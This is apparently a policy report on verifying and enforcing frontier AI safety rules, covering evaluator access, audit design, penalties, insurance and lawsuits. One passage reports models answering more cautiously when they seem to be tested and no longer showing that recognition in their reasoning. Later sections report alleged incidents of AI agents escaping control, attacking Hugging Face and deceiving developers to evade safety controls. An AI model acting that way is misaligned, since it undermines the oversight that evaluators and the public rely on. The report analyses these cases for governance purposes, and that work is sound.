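The assessors have less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

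Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though it may well meet the weaker promise in the accord. That seems right on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Amodei promised, but it would still fall short of the third assurance level, at which an auditor can examine anything and someone other than the developer pays. Both companies also chose their own evaluators, and no law stops either from ending the arrangement if the findings begin to slow it down.

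### Inspections that reveal too much

A developer may resist inspection even if it has nothing to hide from the regulator. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states face a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's weapons programme to prove that it is complying, but a rival may learn from the same information where the state is weak and how to attack it. If the least intrusive inspection that would prove compliance reveals too much, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons.

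Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors thorough enough to prove disarmament could also learn things that would help an attacker.

For a frontier developer, the equivalent danger is that a rival learns its methods. In the earlier two-firm example, a gentler rule left B with 45 percent of future profits, and the least B would accept was about 42 percent. If each week of relative delay lowers B's share by just over two percentage points, B would tolerate an inspection that leaked methods saving A up to about nine days. A leak that saved A ten days would make B refuse a rule it otherwise wanted.

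AI companies have an advantage over states here, because their inspectors don't have to work for a rival. A company's secrets harm it only if they get from the evaluator to a rival. But the same evaluator may serve both firms, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture for this reason, though the company says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

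An evaluator may also need to see the information a developer wants to keep secret. If a developer invented a model that reasons in a form people can't read, the design would be commercially valuable and would make the model harder to oversee. NDTV reports that disputes over such information were a key sticking point in the negotiations.

One option is a clean team, a practice borrowed from company mergers. A small group sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR's team at Anthropic works this way, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

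Developers can also keep the material in a secure facility. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the visiting researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. A more technical version is the secure enclave, which uses special hardware to let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

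Limited disclosure lets the evaluator see more than it publishes. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. At Anthropic, METR has the right to object publicly, which gives outsiders a better chance of noticing when a redaction protects the company's reputation more than its secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

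The pilot shows that evaluators can find serious problems under tight restrictions, though it covered only three weeks of work on one system. Nobody has yet shown that these arrangements keep secrets from rivals. A leak might show up only months later, as an unexplained improvement in another company's model, and even then it would be hard to trace. Regulators could give developers some protection by making evaluators liable for leaks and banning them from working for a rival for a period after they leave.

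### Volkswagen's cars and the official test

Even with good access, an inspector can measure the wrong thing. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during official tests. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide figure at around 11 million.

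The official test missed the fraud for years, starting with cars from the 2009 model year. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that expected American diesels to be clean. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams per mile and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, was mostly within the limit.

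The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception about sixteen months after the study appeared, and only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

An AI developer could train a model to recognise an evaluator's account or style of question and respond more cautiously. A model can also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the visible reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes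 the behaviour harder to detect.

Auditors can come closest to a road test by sampling what a model does for real customers, with their private information removed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when they have no indication of being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples and tests, since a model's dangerous abilities may never appear in an ordinary conversation. If the two sets of results differ, training records could help show whether the developer trained the model to recognise tests.

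### Gaming a schedule of audits

Repeated audits give a firm other ways to cheat. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a measure of its conduct twelve times, at six-month intervals, to an auditor who checks some of the reports. They test five tactics:

- reporting old figures
- adding five percentage points to every figure
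- calculating the figure in five defensible ways and reporting the best
- basing reports on fewer cases
- cheating only when no audit is due

For example, the measure might be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The auditor knows the true share but has to allow for random error in the report. It flags a gap only if the gap exceeds

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the reported share and n is the number of cases it is based on. With 1,000 cases and a share near 50 percent, the auditor flags any gap above 3.1 points, so it would catch a five-point exaggeration. With 100 cases, the threshold rises to 9.8 points, and the auditor would miss the same exaggeration.

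A firm that always adds five points fails its first audit. If it also cuts the number of cases from 1,000 to 100, it escapes detection for all six years under every fixed schedule, however frequent the audits. Requiring at least 500 cases catches it at the first audit, but would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report.

Keeping the schedule secret counters a different tactic, in which a firm that knows which four of its twelve reports the auditor will check tells the truth in those and exaggerates in the other eight without failing a check. A plan to check every report after finding one suspicious gap doesn't stop this firm, because the auditor never finds a gap. When the auditor picks four reports at random and keeps the choice secret, in every simulation it catches a firm that exaggerates throughout, on average about eight months after the first report. A firm that tries to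 guess the schedule delays detection by only about five months more.

Stricter statistical tests protect honest firms from false alarms but take longer to catch dishonest ones. If an auditor checks every third report and corrects for the greater chance of a false alarm over several audits, a firm that reports the best of five figures goes undetected for nine months longer than it would without the correction.

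These results come entirely from simulated data. The simulated firm doesn't weigh penalties or learn from experience, and Burnat and Davidson make no claim about how often real companies behave this way. The simulated auditor also always finds the truth when it looks, which is optimistic for AI. Still, secret dates and a minimum sample size are easy to write into a mandate. A permanent team would find it harder to keep its checks secret because its members have to book interviews and request files, so a regulator could add occasional visits by a second team.

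### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a breach may decide not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants traditionally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

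The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors.

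The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of pollutants, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. This drop matters more than the better reports because it shows that firms changed their conduct once an honest auditor might expose them.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. Copying only one of them would be risky for a regulator. Central payment without re-checks, for example, would still let an auditor save effort by inventing readings.

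Re-checking an AI audit is harder than having a second technician measure the same chimney, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe. A regulator could still re-check the repeatable parts of the audit. The developer would keep a copy of each audited model, and a second team would rerun a random sample of the tests. The revenue levy discussed earlier could pay both teams.

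### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to show why paying auditors for each breach they find can fail. In the model, private regulators act as auditors and choose whether to invest in good detection tools. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. In the main example, the tools cost 1 and detect an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while an auditor without them detects nothing. The government offers a payment of 1.2.

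Under a bounty, an auditor gets the payment only if it catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it gets the payment unless it misses a breach that is later discovered. The table gives the auditor's average profit, calculated from their formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty: with tools | Bounty: without tools | Vigilant: with tools | Vigilant: without tools |
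|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unsafe whatever the auditor does | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe whatever the auditor does | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row is the case where auditing can do the most good. Under a bounty, an auditor with good tools deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it finds no breaches and loses money. Auditors then stop investing in tools, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the auditor earns 0.2 for keeping companies safe and nothing if they cheat undetected, so it buys the tools.

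The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing divided by (1 − q²), where q is the detection rate of a poor auditor. If q is zero, any payment above the extra cost is enough. If a poor auditor catches half of all breaches, the payment has to exceed 1.33 times the extra cost. A much larger payment would encourage strict auditing even where the risks are low, which could slow companies for little benefit.

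The last row shows why auditors can become less vigilant. If companies seem safe whatever happens, an auditor saves money by letting its tools go out of date, and companies may then start to cheat. Bova and colleagues find that some auditors don't invest even under the better scheme.

The vigilant incentive works only if the government can discover what the auditor missed. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would reveal some of these misses, and whistleblowers and accidents would reveal others. An auditor that notices its own earlier mistake would have a reason to keep quiet. A regulator could hold back part of each fee for a few years and still pay most of it if the auditor is the first to report the mistake.

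### Too few qualified auditors

These checks require people who understand frontier models as well as the developers' own staff do. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. Developers compete for the same people and can often pay more. Many experts also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts with shares take part if they disclose them.

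A team of six auditors at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people. Two independent teams at each would take 72, not counting re-checks. A shortage of auditors can also shift relative capability. If developer B has to wait eight weeks for an auditor while developer A already has one on site, the rule delays B even though both face the same tests.

The shortage of evaluators also puts the remedies in conflict. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because auditors were plentiful and there was little harm in one auditor seeing several plants. With only a few qualified AI evaluators, frequent reassignment would expose each of them to several developers' secrets. But evaluators who stay at one company may come to share its outlook. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls auditors who work alongside employees "an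 absolute recipe for cultural capture".

As a compromise, the regulator could assign each team at random to one developer for about two years, then bar its members from working for a rival for a period afterward. It could stagger the changes so that no developer lost its whole team at once. Automated compute accounting could cover every developer in the meantime, and the regulator could send its most experienced people to the firms with the most to gain from cheating.

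## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating

An honest audit report deters cheating only if a penalty is likely to follow. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm complies when the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating:

pF ≥ G

The penalty for cheating has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. If that chance is one half, the penalty has to be at least twice the gain.

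This version assumes that the firm keeps the gain even if the regulator catches it. If a caught firm also forfeits the gain, it keeps G only when it escapes detection, so it complies when

pF ≥ (1 − p)G

Forfeiture lowers the required penalty by exactly G.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for breaching its rules on general-purpose models at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover. If the chance of detection is one half, a developer can expect to profit from cheating when the resulting lead is worth more than 1.5 percent of turnover, or more than 3 percent if getting caught also means losing the lead. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, those thresholds are $300 million and $600 million. The lower threshold is about five and a half days of revenue, and a lead of several weeks over a close rival could easily be worth more.

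| Chance of detection | Largest gain a 3% fine deters if the firm keeps the gain | Largest gain it deters if the firm forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% of turnover | 0.33% of turnover |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 27% |

Making a developer forfeit its gain from cheating adds little deterrence when detection is unlikely, but at a 90 percent chance of detection it makes the largest gain a fine can deter ten times larger. Without forfeiture, a 3 percent fine can't deter a gain of more than 3 percent, even if inspectors catch every violation.

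*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar penalty. In the paper's scenario, users ask an AI company to delete their data, and the company has to remove the data's influence from a trained model. Thorough removal makes the model worse, so the company is tempted to remove only part of that influence. An auditor runs several independent tests, and if the model fails any of them, the company pays a fine and has to complete the removal.

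Repeated tests make this kind of penalty a much stronger deterrent. If each test has a 20 percent chance of exposing a breach, three tests expose it 49 percent of the time and ten expose it 89 percent of the time. With a 3 percent fine and full forfeiture, going from three tests to ten raises the largest gain the auditor can deter from 2.9 to about 25 percent of turnover. The improvement is smaller if one trick can fool every test.

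Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor gets better value by announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect. A regulator could do this and still follow the advice to keep audit dates secret by announcing only the number of checks.

The required penalty also depends on how much a firm loses by complying. In the two-firm example, B gained 1.25 by secretly skipping the slowest checks under the gentler rule. The same breach would gain it 10.75 under the original rule, because honest compliance left B with 33.25 under that rule, compared with 42.75 under the gentler one. If the chance of detection is one half and B keeps the gain, the penalty has to be 2.5 under the gentler rule and 21.5 under the original one. The gentler rule therefore cuts the required penalty by almost nine tenths. Even so, if B's annual revenue is 10 on the same scale, the EU's maximum fine is only 0.3, well short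 of the 2.5 needed.

### Why a lead can outlast the fine

A capability lead is hard to take away. A regulator can order a developer to delete a model, but the researchers will remember which methods worked and can train a replacement faster than they trained the original. Customers who switched to the better model and engineers it helped the firm recruit may also stay.

The lead can also keep growing after the firm has paid its fine. Suppose the lead earns the firm an extra 0.1 percent of annual turnover in the first month, and this amount grows by 10 percent a month because the better model speeds up research. After a year, the firm has gained 2.1 percent of turnover. If the regulator then fines it the full 3 percent, the fine exceeds the gain so far, but the lead brings in another 6.7 percent during the second year. The fine therefore fails to deter the firm even if detection after a year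 is certain.

Growing companies face a weaker fine than the percentage suggests. The EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue, so if a developer's revenue triples in a year, a 3 percent fine is only 1 percent of its current revenue. The fine is also based on a single year's sales, even though the value of a lead depends on profits over many years.

Legislators could raise the maximum fine, but this stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what a firm can pay. If a $1 billion fine would bankrupt a start-up, a $10 billion fine would not deter it any more.

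### Remedies that act on the lead

A penalty can instead reduce the firm's relative capability. The table compares fines with several such remedies, and with making executives personally liable.

| Remedy | Effect on the lead | Effect on customers | Effect on safety | Would a regulator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | None directly | Small, unless prices rise | An unsafe model may stay in use | Most readily |
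| Suspended release | Stops the firm selling the model, but not using it for research | They wait for the new model, or lose one they already use | Protects the public from misuse, but internal dangers remain | Sometimes, after a serious incident |
| Matched delay | Removes the lead if it covers development too | They keep existing models and wait for new ones | Leaves time for the checks the firm skipped | Plausibly, if the law fixes the length in advance |
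| Loss of computing power for research | Slows the next model | They keep their service | Fewer risky experiments, but the firm may cut safety research first | Probably only with a new law |
| Loss of market access | Cuts the revenue that pays for research | They have to find another supplier, perhaps quickly | Removes the model from one market, while it may run elsewhere | Only for the worst breaches |
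| Personal liability | None directly | Almost none | Executives take more care, but may also avoid written records | Against a few prominent people |

With a matched delay, the regulator doesn't have to put a price on the lead. It only has to divide the number of weeks the firm saved by the chance of detection. If a developer skipped ten weeks of checks and the chance of detection was one half, the delay should be twenty weeks. Ten weeks remove the head start, and the other ten make up for the chance that the firm would have escaped detection. If the lead grows with time, the delay has to be longer.

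A delay imposed as a penalty must apply to development as well as release. A developer that can't sell its best model but can still use it to build the next one may lose some revenue but finish the delay with a larger lead. Every extra week also helps rivals that aren't subject to the rule, so the government may hesitate to impose a long delay on a leading domestic firm.

Restricting research computing would harm customers less. If a firm uses half of its chips for capability research, a regulator could cut that share to 5 percent for six months and require the firm to use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research. Inspectors would need compute accounting to check that the firm complied. The regulator could instead make the firm license its methods to rivals, which would erase its lead without delaying anyone. But rivals would then be using methods that nobody had properly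 tested.

Firms also consider whether the regulator would carry out its threat. If u is the chance that the regulator imposes a penalty after finding a breach, the basic condition becomes

puF ≥ G

Suppose a regulator would carry out a threatened fine of 3 percent of turnover 90 percent of the time, but a threatened market ban costing 20 percent of turnover only 10 percent of the time. If it detects half of all violations, the fine deters gains of up to 1.35 percent of turnover and the ban only 1 percent. The ban deters less, despite being harsher, because the firm doesn't expect the regulator to impose it.

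Governments sometimes take harsh steps. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) lists a federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, the month it launched. One suspension is too little evidence to estimate u, particularly for a breach of the rules that hasn't yet caused visible danger.

### What the laws allow

The main laws in the United States and the EU rely mostly on fines.

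| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents, assess risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
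| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing threshold, with registration and publication duties above $500 million in revenue | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Follow a framework similar to California's, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Start of 2027 |
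| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Document models, respect copyright and summarise training data. Models with systemic risk also need testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

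The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, equals about 26 minutes of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. If that developer could gain $300 million by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, deterring it would take $600 million in fines, or 600 separate violations at the California maximum. The EU could fine the same developer $600 million. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, though even that amount would have been small for the largest firms.

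The penalty under SB 53 depends on how serious the breach is (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Only the attorney general can seek it, so a rival or an injured member of the public can't sue under SB 53 when the state doesn't act (McGuireWoods, 2025). Employees, however, can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

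These small fines may still work for simple duties. A developer gains almost nothing by failing to post a document it has already written, and it could lose customers if it is publicly found to have broken the law. The fines are poorly suited to deterring a breach that saves weeks of development. The European Commission can go further than fining a provider and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

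### Allegations and enforcement up to December 2026

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made two documented allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53. In February, the group pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

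According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. This makes enforcement difficult because the company wrote the framework it may have broken. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

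The later allegation, made by the Midas Project in September, is that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle, since a court can check whether a document exists.

SB 53 didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that a mistake. One likely reason for the gap is that a loss of control is reportable only if it causes injury or major property damage. Lawmakers had narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The law has a separate category for incidents in which a model deceives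 its developer to get around safety controls, so some of OpenAI's other incidents might qualify.

State officials turned to broader laws instead. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they intended to take "decisive action". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena soon afterwards (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

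The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but no separate claim under SB 53.

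OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

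If other developers have the same problem, a court order against OpenAI alone would slow OpenAI relative to them. That gives the state a reason to investigate the others promptly, though it doesn't excuse a breach.

In its lawsuit, California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is far less than SB 53's maximum. But the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

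Surrendering profits is the closest legal equivalent to forfeiting the gain from cheating, but it may miss most of the value of a lead. A developer that spends all its revenue on growth could have a large lead and no profits to surrender. An order to change how it tests models would affect its relative capability more.

The case also shows how a firm's cooperation affects detection. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has shared information. If the penalty for withholding evidence is smaller than the penalty the evidence would bring, a guilty firm does better by withholding it. A court could remove that incentive by assuming the missing evidence would have counted against the firm.

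California sued OpenAI despite having a large financial stake in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit suggests that officials will take on a leading developer after a public disaster, but they haven't yet faced the harder choice of slowing one down over a breach that few people have noticed. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, more than twice the seven-week gap between the two leading developers.

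Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, a separate issue from the oversight of frontier development. Florida's lawsuit, filed on 1 June, seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If he is held liable, executives elsewhere may take the threat of personal liability more seriously, although a company can weaken that threat by paying its executives' legal costs.

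### Punishing broken pledges instead of all risks

Larger penalties can also do harm, because a regulator may punish risks that were worth taking. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model this problem as a race between two firms. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm skips them and moves at speed s. The firm that finishes first wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns the most.

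If s is 1.5, two unsafe firms reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones. Their combined return is therefore higher if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, and in this range cutting corners counts as good for society in the model. In general, the limit is 1 − 1/s.

A single firm may prefer to cut corners even when the risk of disaster is much higher. A safe firm gets half the prize against another safe firm and nothing against an unsafe one. If it avoids disaster, an unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe firm and half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner. When a firm is equally likely to face either kind of rival, safety is the better choice only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both firms would do better if both were safe, but each is tempted to cheat.

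In this model, a regulator penalizes an unsafe firm by slowing it down, for example from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, which works like a matched delay. Punishing every unsafe firm reduces cheating in the middle range but also stops firms from taking risks below 33 percent. The regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know the risk in advance.

Han and colleagues therefore let firms pledge to be safe before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both firms make it, and the regulator punishes only a firm that pledges and then cheats. When the risk is low, most firms refuse to pledge and develop quickly without punishment. In much of the middle range, most firms pledge and keep their word. When the risk is high, firms choose safety without a pledge.

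Pledges work in the middle range because a firm that is willing to pledge will still race against a rival that refuses, so the rival gains no lead by refusing. The sanction must still be strong enough to deter cheating. In the version where the firms themselves punish cheats, some firms pledge and then cheat if the punishment slows the honest firm as much as the cheat.

The model counts only the risk-taking firms' losses, and the low-risk range looks less harmless once the public's losses are included. If the public also lost as much as the prize is worth in a disaster, the same arithmetic would lower the limit from 33 to about 17 percent. If the public lost nine times the prize, the limit would be 3.3 percent. With harms that large, a regulator has good reason to punish some risks that no firm pledged to avoid.

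The firms are also identical, so a pledge never slows one more than the other. If B expected a pledge to delay it by ten weeks and A by only three, B might refuse and prefer a race. The sanctions could work only after payments or help with testing had brought B into the agreement.

SB 53 borrows part of this approach. Large developers must publish a framework, but they decide most of what it promises, and the state can penalise them for breaking it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the law is also meant to produce evidence that can inform later policies. The approach encourages mock compliance, because a developer can avoid sanctions by promising little. A regulator could require each promise to name the test, the result that triggers a safeguard and the deadline for putting that safeguard in place.

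In September, the main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on leading developers to agree on a pace of development and let third parties verify it. Their proposal, described in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), is close to the pledge in the model. It would still need a penalty for any firm that signs and then exceeds the agreed pace.

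### Insurance as a substitute for fines

Compulsory liability insurance would make developers pay for risk before an accident happens. An insurer can charge a dangerous firm more, inspect its work, require safety measures or refuse to cover it. Insurance can also make firms careless because the insurer pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurance can help most when firms would otherwise ignore part of the danger. A developer may do so because it couldn't pay for a catastrophe, expects a government bailout, or has overconfident founders. Competition for market share adds to the problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the argument warrants some caution, although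 the company didn't fund the research.

Some insurance requirements would not help. Trout warns against a broad requirement with low coverage, and describes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers merely to tick boxes. Trout favours a narrow requirement for a few major developers, covering catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. The law would ban a developer from using a captive insurer, which it owns itself, because the risk would effectively stay with the firm.

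A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would give them a financial reason to care about each other's safety. If one developer caused an expensive accident, the others would pay part of the bill through their premiums. But because the owners are rivals, they could also set standards that hurt the weakest of them, or learn its secrets through inspections. An independent board could set the premiums and keep the inspectors' files from the members.

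Insurance does less to offset the competitive gain from cheating. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and skips checks, which raises the yearly chance of a full claim by one percentage point. If the insurer notices, the fair premium rises by $100 million. If the insurer has only a 50% chance of noticing, the expected increase is $50 million. The developer would still profit if skipping the checks gained it a lead worth $300 million.

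The premium also reflects only losses the insurer would have to pay, so it leaves out damage above the policy limit and any catastrophe so large that nobody could collect. A hidden training run that causes no accident may produce no claim at all, even if it lets a firm overtake an honest rival. Insurers also have almost no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a premium set too low would reward risk.

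Insurance is therefore better suited to replacing fines for careless accidents than to replacing fines for secretly gaining a lead. It could support tougher penalties if the law allowed only insured developers to train frontier models. An insurer that found a serious breach could then cancel the policy, and the developer would have to stop training. The decision would no longer depend on an elected official, but an insurer with only six customers might hesitate to lose one.

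## Preparing for lobbying, exit and a government that stops enforcing

A penalty deters only if a legislature passes it and officials are willing to use it. A firm that expects a rule to slow it down can fight the bill, weaken the law as it takes effect, and later press officials to enforce it leniently. Drafters should plan for all three, because lobbying costs a frontier developer far less than losing its lead would.

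### Money, dilution and voluntary substitutes

New York's RAISE Act faced attack ads and an attempted rewrite before it passed. Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), ran the ads against the bill's co-sponsor, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The rewrite would have replaced the bill with text that Axios described as "nearly verbatim" to California's SB 53. The final version restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $3 million, but it dropped the original bill's mandatory safety duties and, like SB 53, relied on transparency instead. There is no evidence that the ads caused this change. They may have more effect on later bills, since legislators elsewhere now know that sponsoring one could make them a target.

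The federal government weakened its own proposal. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reports that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American AI leadership. The order he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called the industry's "latest victory", according to *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026). A 90-day wait for the leader alone would have more than erased the seven-week gap between the top two developers in September, but a 30-day wait would not. The shorter review is easier for a leader to accept, but it gives examiners a third of the time.

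Firms often welcome a voluntary programme that might make a law seem unnecessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order, according to Newsday. The order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, so a developer can in principle refuse a review that becomes too burdensome. In August the White House decided to keep the review criteria secret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this annoyed smaller developers, who can't prepare for tests they haven't seen.

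The table lists what firms supported or opposed. The last column is an inference from each firm's position in the market.

| Firm or group | Position | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Drafted a federal bill, and supported the June order and the White House accord | The same checks for its largest rivals, and one federal rule in place of some state ones |
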